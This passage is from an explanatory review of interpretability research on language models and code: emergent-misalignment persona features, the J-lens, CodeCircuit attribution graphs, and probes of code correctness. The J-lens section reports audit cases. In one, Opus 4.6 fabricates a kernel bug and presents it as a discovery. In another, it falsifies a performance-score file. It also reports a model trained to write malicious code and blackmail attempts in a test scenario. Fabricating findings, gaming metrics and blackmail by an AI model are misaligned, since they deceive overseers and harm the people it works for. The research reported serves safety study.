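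Wang and colleagues regard the first row as an early warning, because misalignment appears once the share of insecure code is large enough. But an alarm based on the feature would have flagged the model trained on 5 percent insecure code, which was not misaligned by their measure. The alarm would have been useful in the third row, because the model trained to cheat was more likely to remove safety checks and to give confident answers that required tools it didn't have. The 44 questions don't test for these behaviors.

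The last row suggests that training on the vulnerabilities programmers accidentally write in ordinary code doesn't have the same effect as training on thousands of synthetic answers that are all insecure. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that clearly malicious human data could have that effect.

### Replication in open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, but other researchers have found similar features in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features in four open models before and after fine-tuning. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the model's identity as an assistant, as one would expect if losing the helpful persona contributes to misalignment. Steering single features caused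 an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and returned misaligned models' rates of such answers to nearly their original level.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. This and OpenAI's result for real vulnerable functions suggest that the form of the training data matters as well as its content.

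A better test of whether the persona causes misalignment is to make it unavailable during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of harmful data share a small set of directions that exist before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 to 0.0 percent, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4 percent. Each experiment had a matched random control, which makes it unlikely that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Removing the directions from the weight updates instead left misalignment at 26.6 percent, so the result seems to depend on whether the model can express the persona while it learns.

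Casademunt and colleagues had earlier used a similar method on insecure code. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), they removed selected directions during fine-tuning but not during testing, so masking can't explain the resulting drop in misalignment. The drop was about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a Mistral model. This is the best evidence that such directions help cause the misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, though it comes from different models and the directions may not match OpenAI's feature.

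The behaviour is well replicated. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models gave less aligned answers after training on insecure code than versions of the same models trained on secure code. But how far the misbehaviour spreads depends on the fine-tuning method, at least in the Qwen2.5 models studied in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

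### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Researchers name an SAE's directions after it has learned them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead started with a word and looked for the direction in each layer that makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later. They worked at Anthropic with newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

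Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, refines the logit lens that Kargaran and colleagues used by correcting for the layers between the activation and the output. It measures how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, would change the final activation at that token or a later one, $t'$. Averaging over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

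Multiplying this average by the model's output matrix gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging matters because a change can promote a word for reasons specific to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions, typically up to 25, the J-space. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

The researchers tested a concept by swapping it for another. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though neither the question nor the answer contains the word. If the activation has a component of 4 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With "ant" swapped in, the model answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the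 answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model seems to compute the answer from the intermediate concept, because swapping the concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. This makes it less likely that the "ant" direction works only because it contains some of the answer "6". Gurnee and colleagues also represented the intermediate concepts by average activations, without the J-lens, and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part, which held most of the variation, did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they kept the J-space values for the concept fixed. This test compares two parts of the same concept, rather than comparing a concept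 with a random vector.

One of their experiments clearly shows that a concept can be recoverable in every case but used only in some. They gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in both tasks. The model must have another representation of Spanish that it uses to write the language. The test covered only eight passages, but the difference between the two tasks was nearly absolute.

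### What the J-space shows about code

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token and tested the model on 14 tasks. The model did much worse on two-step questions but hardly worse on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps. None of the 14 tasks involved programming, so it's unclear which parts of writing code depend on the J-space, and writing familiar syntax may not depend on it at all. The J-lens is also poorly suited to a concept like "off-by-one error" because it has directions only for single tokens.

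The evidence about code comes from individual transcripts. In one, the J-lens shows Sonnet 4.5 registering a bug in code it is reading. Others come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one of these, the model failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens when it made that decision, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another session, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. The J-lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that Anthropic had trained to write malicious code.

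Gurnee and colleagues chose these examples, and a long session has thousands of tokens at which a suggestive word could appear by chance. Knowing how often "fake" appears when Opus 4.6 reports a genuine bug would show how much that reading means. The readings also don't show that the concept affected what the model did, since "Spanish" was just as readable when the model didn't rely on it.

They did intervene in a scenario unrelated to code, a test designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, but it did so in 13 of 180 after they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". This suggests that recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour. A similar experiment on the kernel session would remove the direction for "fake" just before the decision and count how often the model still invents a bug. Removing equally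 strong directions for unrelated words would serve as a control.

Outsiders can't run that experiment on Opus 4.6, but they can apply the J-lens to open models. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one, and Gurnee and colleagues have put readings from open models online. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory inspired much of the work. Expert comments help readers judge the comparison with the brain, but they can't replace repeating the swaps and removals on an open model, preferably with some programming tasks.

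## Predicting correctness from hidden states and attribution graphs

Someone has to notice a suggestive word like "fake" in the J-lens and decide what it means. To flag faulty lines automatically, researchers can instead train a classifier to predict errors from a model's internals. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained one on maps of a model's computation and concluded that the model's internal representations encode whether its code is correct.

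As with any probe, though, such a classifier may use information that never affects what the model writes. For example, if long prompts usually describe hard problems, a classifier can predict many failures from prompt length alone, so its success wouldn't mean that the model had evaluated its own code.

### How CodeCircuit builds an attribution graph

He and colleagues had Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the model Tahimic and Cheng studied, solve MBPP problems in Python, Java and C++. For each line of code, they used Ameisen and colleagues' method to build an attribution graph, which maps how much each internal component contributed to the model's output at that point.

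The graph describes a replacement model, in which a transcoder stands in for each feed-forward step. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses the step's input to predict the step's output instead of rebuilding its own input. Since the prediction is never perfect, the replacement model adds back whatever is missing as an error term:

$$m = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + e$$

Here $m$ is the true output of the feed-forward step, $f$ contains the strengths of the transcoder's features, and $e$ is the error. With the errors included, the replacement model gives the same output as the original on that input.

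The method also keeps the attention outputs and scaling factors from that run fixed. Each feature then has a linear effect on later ones, so a single number can describe the connection from feature $i$ to feature $j$:

$$w_{ij} = a_i \; v_{\text{in},j}^{\top} J_{ij}\, v_{\text{out},i}$$

The first factor, $a_i$, is the strength of feature $i$. The rest is the effect of each unit of that strength on the input of feature $j$, which depends on the direction $i$ writes, the direction $j$ responds to, and how the layers in between transform the vector. If feature $i$ has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of $j$, the edge has a weight of 2. If an error term adds 1 and a token's starting vector adds 0.5, the total input is 3.5, ignoring constants.

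He and colleagues then pruned each graph, keeping the most influential nodes up to a threshold of 80 percent, and summarised it as a list of numbers. These include the number of nodes and edges, how densely the nodes are connected, whether the graph falls into separate pieces, how many features come from each layer, and how much influence the error terms have. They also include the probability of the model's top token and the entropy of its output. A classifier made of decision trees was trained to predict from these numbers whether a line was correct. The numbers describe the shape of the graph, but not what its features represent.

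### Scores and line numbers

The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the range of scores when the classifier was trained on one of the other two languages.

| Language | Lines | Labeled wrong | CodeCircuit | Best baseline | Trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,447 | 18.4% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| Java | 3,126 | 38.3% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
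| C++ | 3,423 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.59 |

Even in Python, catching 95 percent of the wrong lines would also mean flagging 78 percent of the correct ones. He and colleagues say the signals generalise across languages, but most of the advantage disappears when the classifier is applied to a language other than the one it was trained on. The baselines are mostly ready-made scores, such as the model's confidence in its output, while CodeCircuit learns from labeled lines. The comparison includes neither an ordinary probe nor a classifier that uses only the line number.

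The line number matters because the researchers told GPT-4o, which judged each line, to count every line after a task violation as wrong too. Suppose each line has a 5 percent chance of violating the task if no earlier line has. Then 5 percent of first lines and 40 percent of tenth lines would be labeled wrong. Scoring lines only by their position would give an AUROC of about 0.68 for ten-line programs and 0.75 for 30-line programs.

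CodeCircuit's classifier can probably estimate a line's position in the program. One of its inputs is the total number of active features, which should grow as the text gets longer, and this number differed clearly between correct and incorrect lines. He et al. skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, which limits the range of lengths but doesn't remove the cue. They report that the AUROC rises from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as Python programs grow from 10 to 30 lines. They attribute this to richer activations in longer code, but line position alone would also produce a rise.

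The classifier could also be using problem difficulty as a cue, since He et al. don't compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem. They also don't say whether they kept all lines of a program together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If lines from one program appeared in both sets, the classifier could score well partly by recognising the program.

### One repaired binary search

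The best evidence that the graphs reveal something the model uses comes from an intervention. Gemma had written a binary search containing these lines:

```
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) // 2
    ...
    else:
        high = mid
```

If the list is `[1]` and the target is 0, `low`, `high` and `mid` are all 0 and never change, so the loop runs forever. The last line should be `high = mid - 1`. In the attribution graph, He and colleagues found a feature in the middle layers that they interpret as "greedy matching". When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line.

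This suggests that the feature contributed to the error, but it doesn't test the classifier, which uses properties such as graph density and has no information about what the feature represents. It is also a single example, and although He et al. mention other corrections from strengthening features, they report no success rate or results for control features. Controls matter because removing even an irrelevant direction fixed some programs in Tahimic and Cheng's experiment.

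A good follow-up would use binary searches with the condition `low < high`, where `high = mid` is usually correct. If zeroing the feature made the model write `high = mid - 1` there too, the feature would affect which of the two common lines the model writes, regardless of which is correct.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Any computation that the transcoders fail to reproduce ends up in the error terms, where the graph can't explain it. To account for this, He and colleagues keep the errors as nodes and measure their influence, which they treat as a sign of the model's uncertainty. But a large error may also mean that the transcoder poorly reproduces the model's computation on that kind of code, even if the model processes the code reliably.

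Holding the attention outputs fixed is a more serious problem for code. Gao and colleagues' small model used attention to find the line that defined a variable. If a model attends to the wrong line, an attribution graph can show the wrong value being passed through the model, but not why the model attended to that line. He and colleagues acknowledge that their linear description holds only when these parts of the run are frozen, but they don't discuss what this means for variable lookups.

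Pruning can change the graph properties that the classifier uses. A graph may split into disconnected parts because the model processed the problem in a fragmented way, as He and colleagues suggest, or because pruning removed many weak connections. They regard the pruned graph as a faithful circuit. They could test this by keeping only the remaining components active and checking whether the model still writes the same line, as Gao and colleagues did with their circuits. The only limitation He and colleagues discuss at length is how much computation the graphs require.

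### Detecting bugs in existing code

CodeCircuit examines a model while it writes code, but a classifier can also use the activations of a model that reads finished code. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B Java functions from before and after a bug fix. They selected the SAE features that differed most between the two versions and used them to train a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees, to recognise buggy functions. Their baselines included classifiers based on word frequencies and three fine-tuned encoders.

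| Dataset | Number of bugs | Best F1 with SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java | 90 | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval | 162 | 0.67 |

Half of the functions are buggy, so always answering "buggy" would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as the best result on HumanEval. The 0.89 comes from a test set of only about 36 functions, and the researchers tried many combinations of layers and numbers of features. Still, their scores were higher than the baselines'.

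Using two versions of each function controls well for difficulty, because the problem stays largely the same, but it doesn't control for length or for the typical appearance of a fix, such as an added check. Melo and colleagues warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns, citing Heap and colleagues' results for random networks. Melo and colleagues didn't intervene on the features, so the results don't show whether either model would use them when writing Java.

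Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that models detect security vulnerabilities internally, but that stronger signals about what the code does obscure the vulnerability signal. In deep layers, the difference between the average vulnerable and average safe activations had less than 5 percent of the length of the overall average activation. That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because adding the same large vector to every activation would lower it without making the two groups harder to separate. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the difference with the variation within each group, is better evidence, and it also peaked in intermediate layers and then fell.

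SAGE trains an SAE with an extra term in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction and few active features, as usual. The third rewards features that help separate vulnerable code from safe code, so the labels partly determine which features the SAE learns. Shan and colleagues report that this raised the signal-to-noise ratio up to 12.7 times. But the increase occurs in the added SAE, which passes nothing back to the language model, so it can't affect what the model writes.

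They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for CodeLlama-7B and Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model that answered from a prompt. The Matthews correlation coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned CodeLlama | Linear probe | SAGE | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| PrimeVul | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
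| PreciseBugs | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

To reduce memorisation, Shan and colleagues removed training functions that closely resembled test functions in BigVul and PrimeVul, and limited the PreciseBugs test to code from after January 2023. They didn't control for code length or compare each vulnerable function with its own repaired version. They also cut long PreciseBugs files to a window around the known bug or its fix, so every method had a hint that a real user wouldn't have.

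Shan and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.79 to 0.11 to the base model's lack of knowledge about new attacks. The drop could also mean that the classifier learned quirks of BigVul that are absent from PreciseBugs. They don't claim to have eliminated such shortcuts, and they call their account of the vulnerability signal descriptive, not causal.

### Predicting failure before the first token

Researchers can also apply a probe before the model has written any code, as Tahimic and Cheng did with their features. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, recorded Qwen3-4B's activation at the last prompt token for 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. A linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed everything in the activations that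 varied linearly with prompt length, the probe still scored 0.842.

This controls carefully for length but not for difficulty. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 88 percent of the easy ones and 12 percent of the hard ones. A probe that detects only difficulty scores every easy problem above every hard one. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one is easy and the unsolved one hard 77.4 percent of the time (0.88 × 0.88). In another 21.1 percent of pairs, both are easy or both are hard, and these ties count as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.774 + 0.106 = 0.88, about the same as Di Cicco's, even though the probe has no information about any bug.

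LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, so Di Cicco could have tested how well those labels alone predict failure. Even with that control, the probe could at best estimate the model's chance of solving a problem, because the activation at the end of the prompt is the same for every attempt at it.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

To separate difficulty from information about a particular attempt, researchers can compare correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this with a simple formula. If λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both solutions are for the same problem, then

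$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

A probe that detects only difficulty gives both solutions to a problem the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. With one attempt per problem, as in Di Cicco's experiment, λ is zero and the overall AUROC provides no information about individual attempts.

Bulut applied the comparison to maths solutions from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. A probe that read the activations after four generated tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 overall, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough of both correct and incorrect attempts. A probe trained on differences within problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, so the activations contained a little information about the attempt itself.

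The result may depend on the model and on when the probe reads its activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they could still separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states beat the best prompt-based predictor by only 2.4 points when predicting correctness, but by 7.4 points when predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up. That difference makes sense because refusal is the model's own behavior, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Neither paper studied code.

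In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) ran a correct and an incorrect solution to each coding task through four open models, then looked for the direction along which the differences between the two solutions' activations varied most. This direction identified correct programs better than the models' output probabilities or stated confidence. Using it to choose among generated solutions raised the pass rate on HumanEval by 21.3 percent on average, compared with 17.7 percent for an existing ranking model. On BigCodeBench the gain was 51.1 percent, but choosing at random already gave 32.5 percent.

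Style, unlike difficulty, might explain why the direction ranks one solution to a task above another. In the training pairs, the correct program was the benchmark's reference solution and the incorrect one came from a language model, so the direction could partly represent the difference between those two sources. That difference can't fully explain the ranking results, because all the ranked candidates came from a model.

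Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove differences in style by introducing small bugs into correct programs, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`. On BigCodeBench, a direction computed from these pairs separated the correct and buggy versions with high accuracy, but it didn't transfer to ranking the benchmark's own candidate solutions. One possible reason is that the direction detects code that looks out of place, while a model's own mistakes often look natural. They also found that the best prompt and the best place to read the activation differed between benchmarks, which makes a single, general representation of correctness less likely.

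In one example from the 2025 paper, the classifier and the model ranked two programs differently. The task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and the incorrect program went through the odd positions instead. The direction ranked the correct program higher, but CodeLlama 7B assigned a higher probability to the incorrect one. The activations therefore contained information that favoured the correct program, but not enough to make the model assign it the higher probability. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used the direction only to rank finished programs, so their results do not show whether it affects the code a model writes.

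## When an answer is present before the model can use it

In the odd-numbers example, CodeLlama's activations favoured the correct program while its output probabilities favoured the incorrect one. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which a model can use such information. They call an answer "available" at a layer if a linear probe can read it from that layer's activation. They call it "ready" if the model's remaining layers can also decode it from that activation after the code has been removed.

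### The same computation with and without a loop

Models can answer differently when two programs do exactly the same thing. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had found that unrolling a loop, which means writing out each repetition as a separate statement, lowered accuracy more than any other semantics-preserving edit they tried. Chen and colleagues therefore built matched pairs. Shortened and with other names, one of their loop programs looks like this:

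```
def update(count, x, y):
    for _ in range(count):
        x, y = y, x + 1
    return x

result = update(4, 3, 4)
# The value of result is "
```

The unrolled version of the loop sets `x = 3` and `y = 4`, then repeats the line `x, y = y, x + 1` four times. The pair (x, y) goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the answer is 5. Both prompts stop just before the answer, which is always a single digit.

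Loops and unrolled loops are two of six task families. The others copy a value unchanged, do arithmetic, choose a branch, or pass values through nested function calls. Each family has 4,050 programs, for a total of 24,300. The study covers sixteen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but most of the detailed experiments use Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers.

### Moving an activation out of its program

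To measure availability, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on each layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. Each probe classifies the activation as one of the ten digits or as an eleventh class, trained on programs with longer answers, so that it doesn't have to output a digit for every program.

The readiness test, context-stripped decoding, adapts a method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) for describing activations in words. The method moves an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there. With activations taken from successively later layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great", the model described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally the king.

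For the loop program at layer 12, context-stripped decoding works as follows:

1. Run the full prompt and save the last token's activation after layer 12.
2. Start a second run on the comment alone, `# The value of result is "`.
3. After layer 12 of this run, replace the last token's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. They can attend to the comment but not to the code.
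5. Subtract the logits that the comment produces without any replacement.

The last step is there because the bare comment already favours some digits, especially 1. Its most likely digit is typically about fifteen times as probable as its least likely one. With $z_{\text{patch}}$ for the logits after the replacement and $z_{\text{base}}$ for those of the bare comment, the method's prediction is the highest entry of

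$$\text{softmax}\left(z_{\text{patch}} - z_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Digit | Bare comment | With the saved activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The test counts this as a correct 5, although the model would still write 1. Readiness therefore means that the activation raises the right digit more than it raises the alternatives, which doesn't guarantee that the model can produce the answer. Chen and colleagues tested how often it can in another experiment, where they moved activations from the first ready layer into a nearly identical comment and took the model's most likely token, with no subtraction. The model wrote the right digit in only 20 to 44 percent of cases, depending on the task. With activations from earlier layers, it did so in only 3 to 18 percent, so readiness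 does coincide with a real change.

### One program through 28 layers

If the loop program follows the averages for loops across all sixteen models, then in a 28-layer network the probe would first read 5 around layer 3, and the stripped prompt would first favour 5 around layer 12. When the model still gets the answer wrong, the wrong digit tends to overtake the right one late. In 82 such failures that the researchers traced in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it did so for good at a median of layer 22.

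Chen and colleagues call the interval between availability and readiness "brewing." It lasted an average of 10.7 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, about 38 percent of the network's depth, and ranged from 24 to 42 percent of depth across the sixteen models.

Layer 3 is very early for a value that changes four times, so the probe may be computing part of the answer itself, as in the Karel experiments. With an even number of iterations, this loop returns the starting value of `x` plus half the iteration count, a sum that a linear probe can compute from the inputs. In the family that copies a value unchanged, the answer already appears in the code as a digit. Availability came earliest there, after 10 percent of the layers, and brewing lasted longest, at 43 percent. Part of the gap may therefore be the layers the model uses to combine the inputs after they reach the last token.

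Lucky guesses by the probe can also make an answer look available too early, because only the first correct layer counts. If a probe were right 20 percent of the time at each layer, independently, it would be right at least once in the first four layers for 59 percent of programs. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis requiring two or three correct layers in a row, and the average gap stayed at around ten layers. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and a lucky guess can persist from one to the next.

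The order of the two events also varies across programs. The probe was correct first, or at the same layer, in 74.2 percent of them. In many of the rest, the stripped prompt must have favoured the right digit before the probe did. These cases can't produce a negative gap, because readiness by definition requires a correct probe at the same layer.

### Four outcomes and what they hide

The researchers sort programs by whether they reach readiness and what happens afterwards. A resolved program reaches it and ends with the right answer, while an overprocessed one reaches it and ends with a wrong answer. A program that never becomes ready counts as misresolved if the stripped prompt settles on one digit in the last quarter of the layers, and as unresolved if it doesn't. The shares for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B leave out the few programs whose answer no probe could read:

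| Task | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a value | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Arithmetic | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Branches | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Function calls | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Loops | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Unrolled loops | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |

How the model fails depends on what makes a program harder. When arithmetic programs grew from two steps to four, the overprocessed share rose from 25.4 to 47.5 percent. When function calls went from one level deep to three, the unresolved share rose from 19.1 to 57.4 percent. Final accuracy fell in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model loses finished answers in longer arithmetic programs and fails to finish them when function calls are nested more deeply.

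"Overprocessed" may be too strong a word for some of these programs, because only 74.6 percent of the programs that reached readiness stayed ready for three layers in a row. If a state favours the right digit for only a layer or two while changing from one wrong digit to another, later layers haven't spoiled a finished answer.

Readiness is also neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct answer. By the published counts, 39 percent of the programs that became ready ended with a wrong answer (6,240 of 16,045), and about 13 percent of the model's correct answers came from programs that never became ready (1,460 of 11,265).

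### Answers that may still need the code

An activation can fail in the stripped prompt because the model can't use it, or because the model uses it together with the code. For example, a model could hold a number s, either −1 or +1, at the last token and output the sign of s × k, where k is 1 when code is present and 0 otherwise. A probe reads s perfectly, but without code the product is always 0, so s never becomes ready. When code is present, flipping s always flips the output, so the model does use s, but context-stripped decoding would miss this.

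Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain that, in the original method, removing the context guarantees that the remaining layers get nothing more from the source prompt, so a success shows that those layers can decode the information. They also caution that those layers may add information of their own. This reasoning applies to the example here, but it doesn't make a failure evidence that the model couldn't have used the activation in its original place.

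Chen and colleagues checked the method in two ways. First, they kept the original prompt but blocked attention from the question to the code after a chosen layer. Accuracy across layers followed a curve of nearly the same shape as with context-stripped decoding, with a correlation of 0.978. Second, they replaced the original comment with three different ones, and the correlation was 0.971. These results suggest that neither the wording nor the transplant causes the failures. But the blocked model can't use the code either, so the first check doesn't show how useful the activation is when the code is available. The correlations also don't show that the accuracies were similar, since accuracies of 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent would correlate perfectly with accuracies half as high.

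Among the programs whose correct answers never became ready, context-stripped decoding at the last layer gave the right digit for only 28.4 percent. Chen and colleagues interpret these cases partly as evidence for dependence on context, but missing context can't explain the failures at the last layer. No attention is left to run after that layer, so the transferred activation goes straight to the output matrix, exactly as in the original run, where it produced the right answer. The cause must be the subtraction or the way the method pools all the tokens that aren't digits. Programs whose answer is 1 would be especially at risk, because the subtraction takes the most from that digit. Without the subtraction, availability still came before readiness in all sixteen models, but the shares of the four outcomes shifted.

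To test for context dependence at each layer, researchers could swap the last token's activation between two programs with different answers while leaving the code in place. If the output follows the swapped activation at layer 8, but patching into a prompt without the code works only at layer 12, the model could use the state four layers earlier than the stripped prompt indicates.

It is also unclear how far the pattern extends to ordinary code. The researchers tested their models on CRUXEval-O, a benchmark in which a model predicts what short Python functions return, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 50.5 percent of 200 examples right. Because the answers span several tokens, they used the benchmark only to compare the models' overall ability and did not measure availability or readiness. One result does show that a model's output can be misleading. The smallest Qwen coder scored 1.0 percent, mostly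 because it copied the question marks that stood in for the answer, while its instruction-tuned version scored 27.0 percent.

### Putting an earlier activation back

Some interventions left the code unchanged. For overprocessed programs, Chen and colleagues took the activation from the first ready layer and mixed it into the activation two layers later, with a weight of 30 percent. This corrected 47.8 percent of the wrong answers on average. For unresolved programs, they mixed the first activation from which the probe had read the answer into one of the last few layers, and this corrected 22 to 38 percent.

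As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to programs that the model had answered correctly. In the first experiment, only 60 percent of the arithmetic programs stayed correct, compared with 84 to 100 percent of programs in the second. If the correction and damage rates for arithmetic held for all arithmetic programs, the mixing would fix about 550 answers and break about 400. This control measures how often the procedure breaks correct answers, but it can't show that the corrections depend on the particular activation. An ordinary disturbance can also correct errors, as the random vectors did in the type-prediction study.

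The researchers also used the correct answer to choose the activation, taking it from the first layer that favoured the right digit. Mixing in an activation selected for favouring 5 should make a 5 more likely. A fairer comparison would use a layer of the same program that favours another digit, such as 4, and count how often the output changes to 4. If this worked equally often, it would mean that mixing can push the model towards any digit that one of its layers favours.

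A removal experiment gives better evidence about where the wrong digit comes from. In 53 of the 82 traced failures, attention was the largest contributor to the wrong digit at the layer where that digit took the lead. Removing the part of that attention output that favoured the wrong digit over the right one restored the correct answer in 17 percent of these cases, while removing a random direction restored none. Feed-forward steps were more important in the Llama and DeepSeek models.

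### Why the loop does better

The model resolved the loop version more often than the unrolled version, 35.5 percent against 28.0, even though the unrolled version doesn't require it to count iterations. The answer became available at about the same point in both. The main difference was that in more of the unrolled programs, the answer never became ready to use.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues compared 107 matched pairs that update two variables, like the example above. The two versions looked similar up to layer 21. From layer 22, the model increasingly favoured the correct digit in the loop version, and by layer 26 that digit's logit was 2.76 higher than in the unrolled version. Over these layers, the feed-forward steps increased the difference, while attention reduced it.

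They then copied outputs from the loop run into the unrolled run, for 70 pairs in which the unrolled version had given a wrong answer:

| Copied into the unrolled run | Logit gap closed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward outputs, layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output, layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output, layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output, layer 26, unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

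The paper compares the first row with the last, but the unrelated program supplied only one layer. When each program supplied one layer, the matched program closed twice as much of the gap and corrected one answer instead of none. The logits support a contribution from the late feed-forward steps, but the corrected answers provide little evidence about whether that contribution has to come from the matching program.

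The location also seems too late in the network to explain the gap. Loop programs that became ready did so around 42 percent of the way through the network on average, well before layer 25. A stronger push towards the right digit near the end may explain why the loop's final answers are better, but it doesn't explain why fewer unrolled programs become ready in the middle layers. The researchers limit their claim to this model and to programs with two variables.

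### When a name contradicts the code

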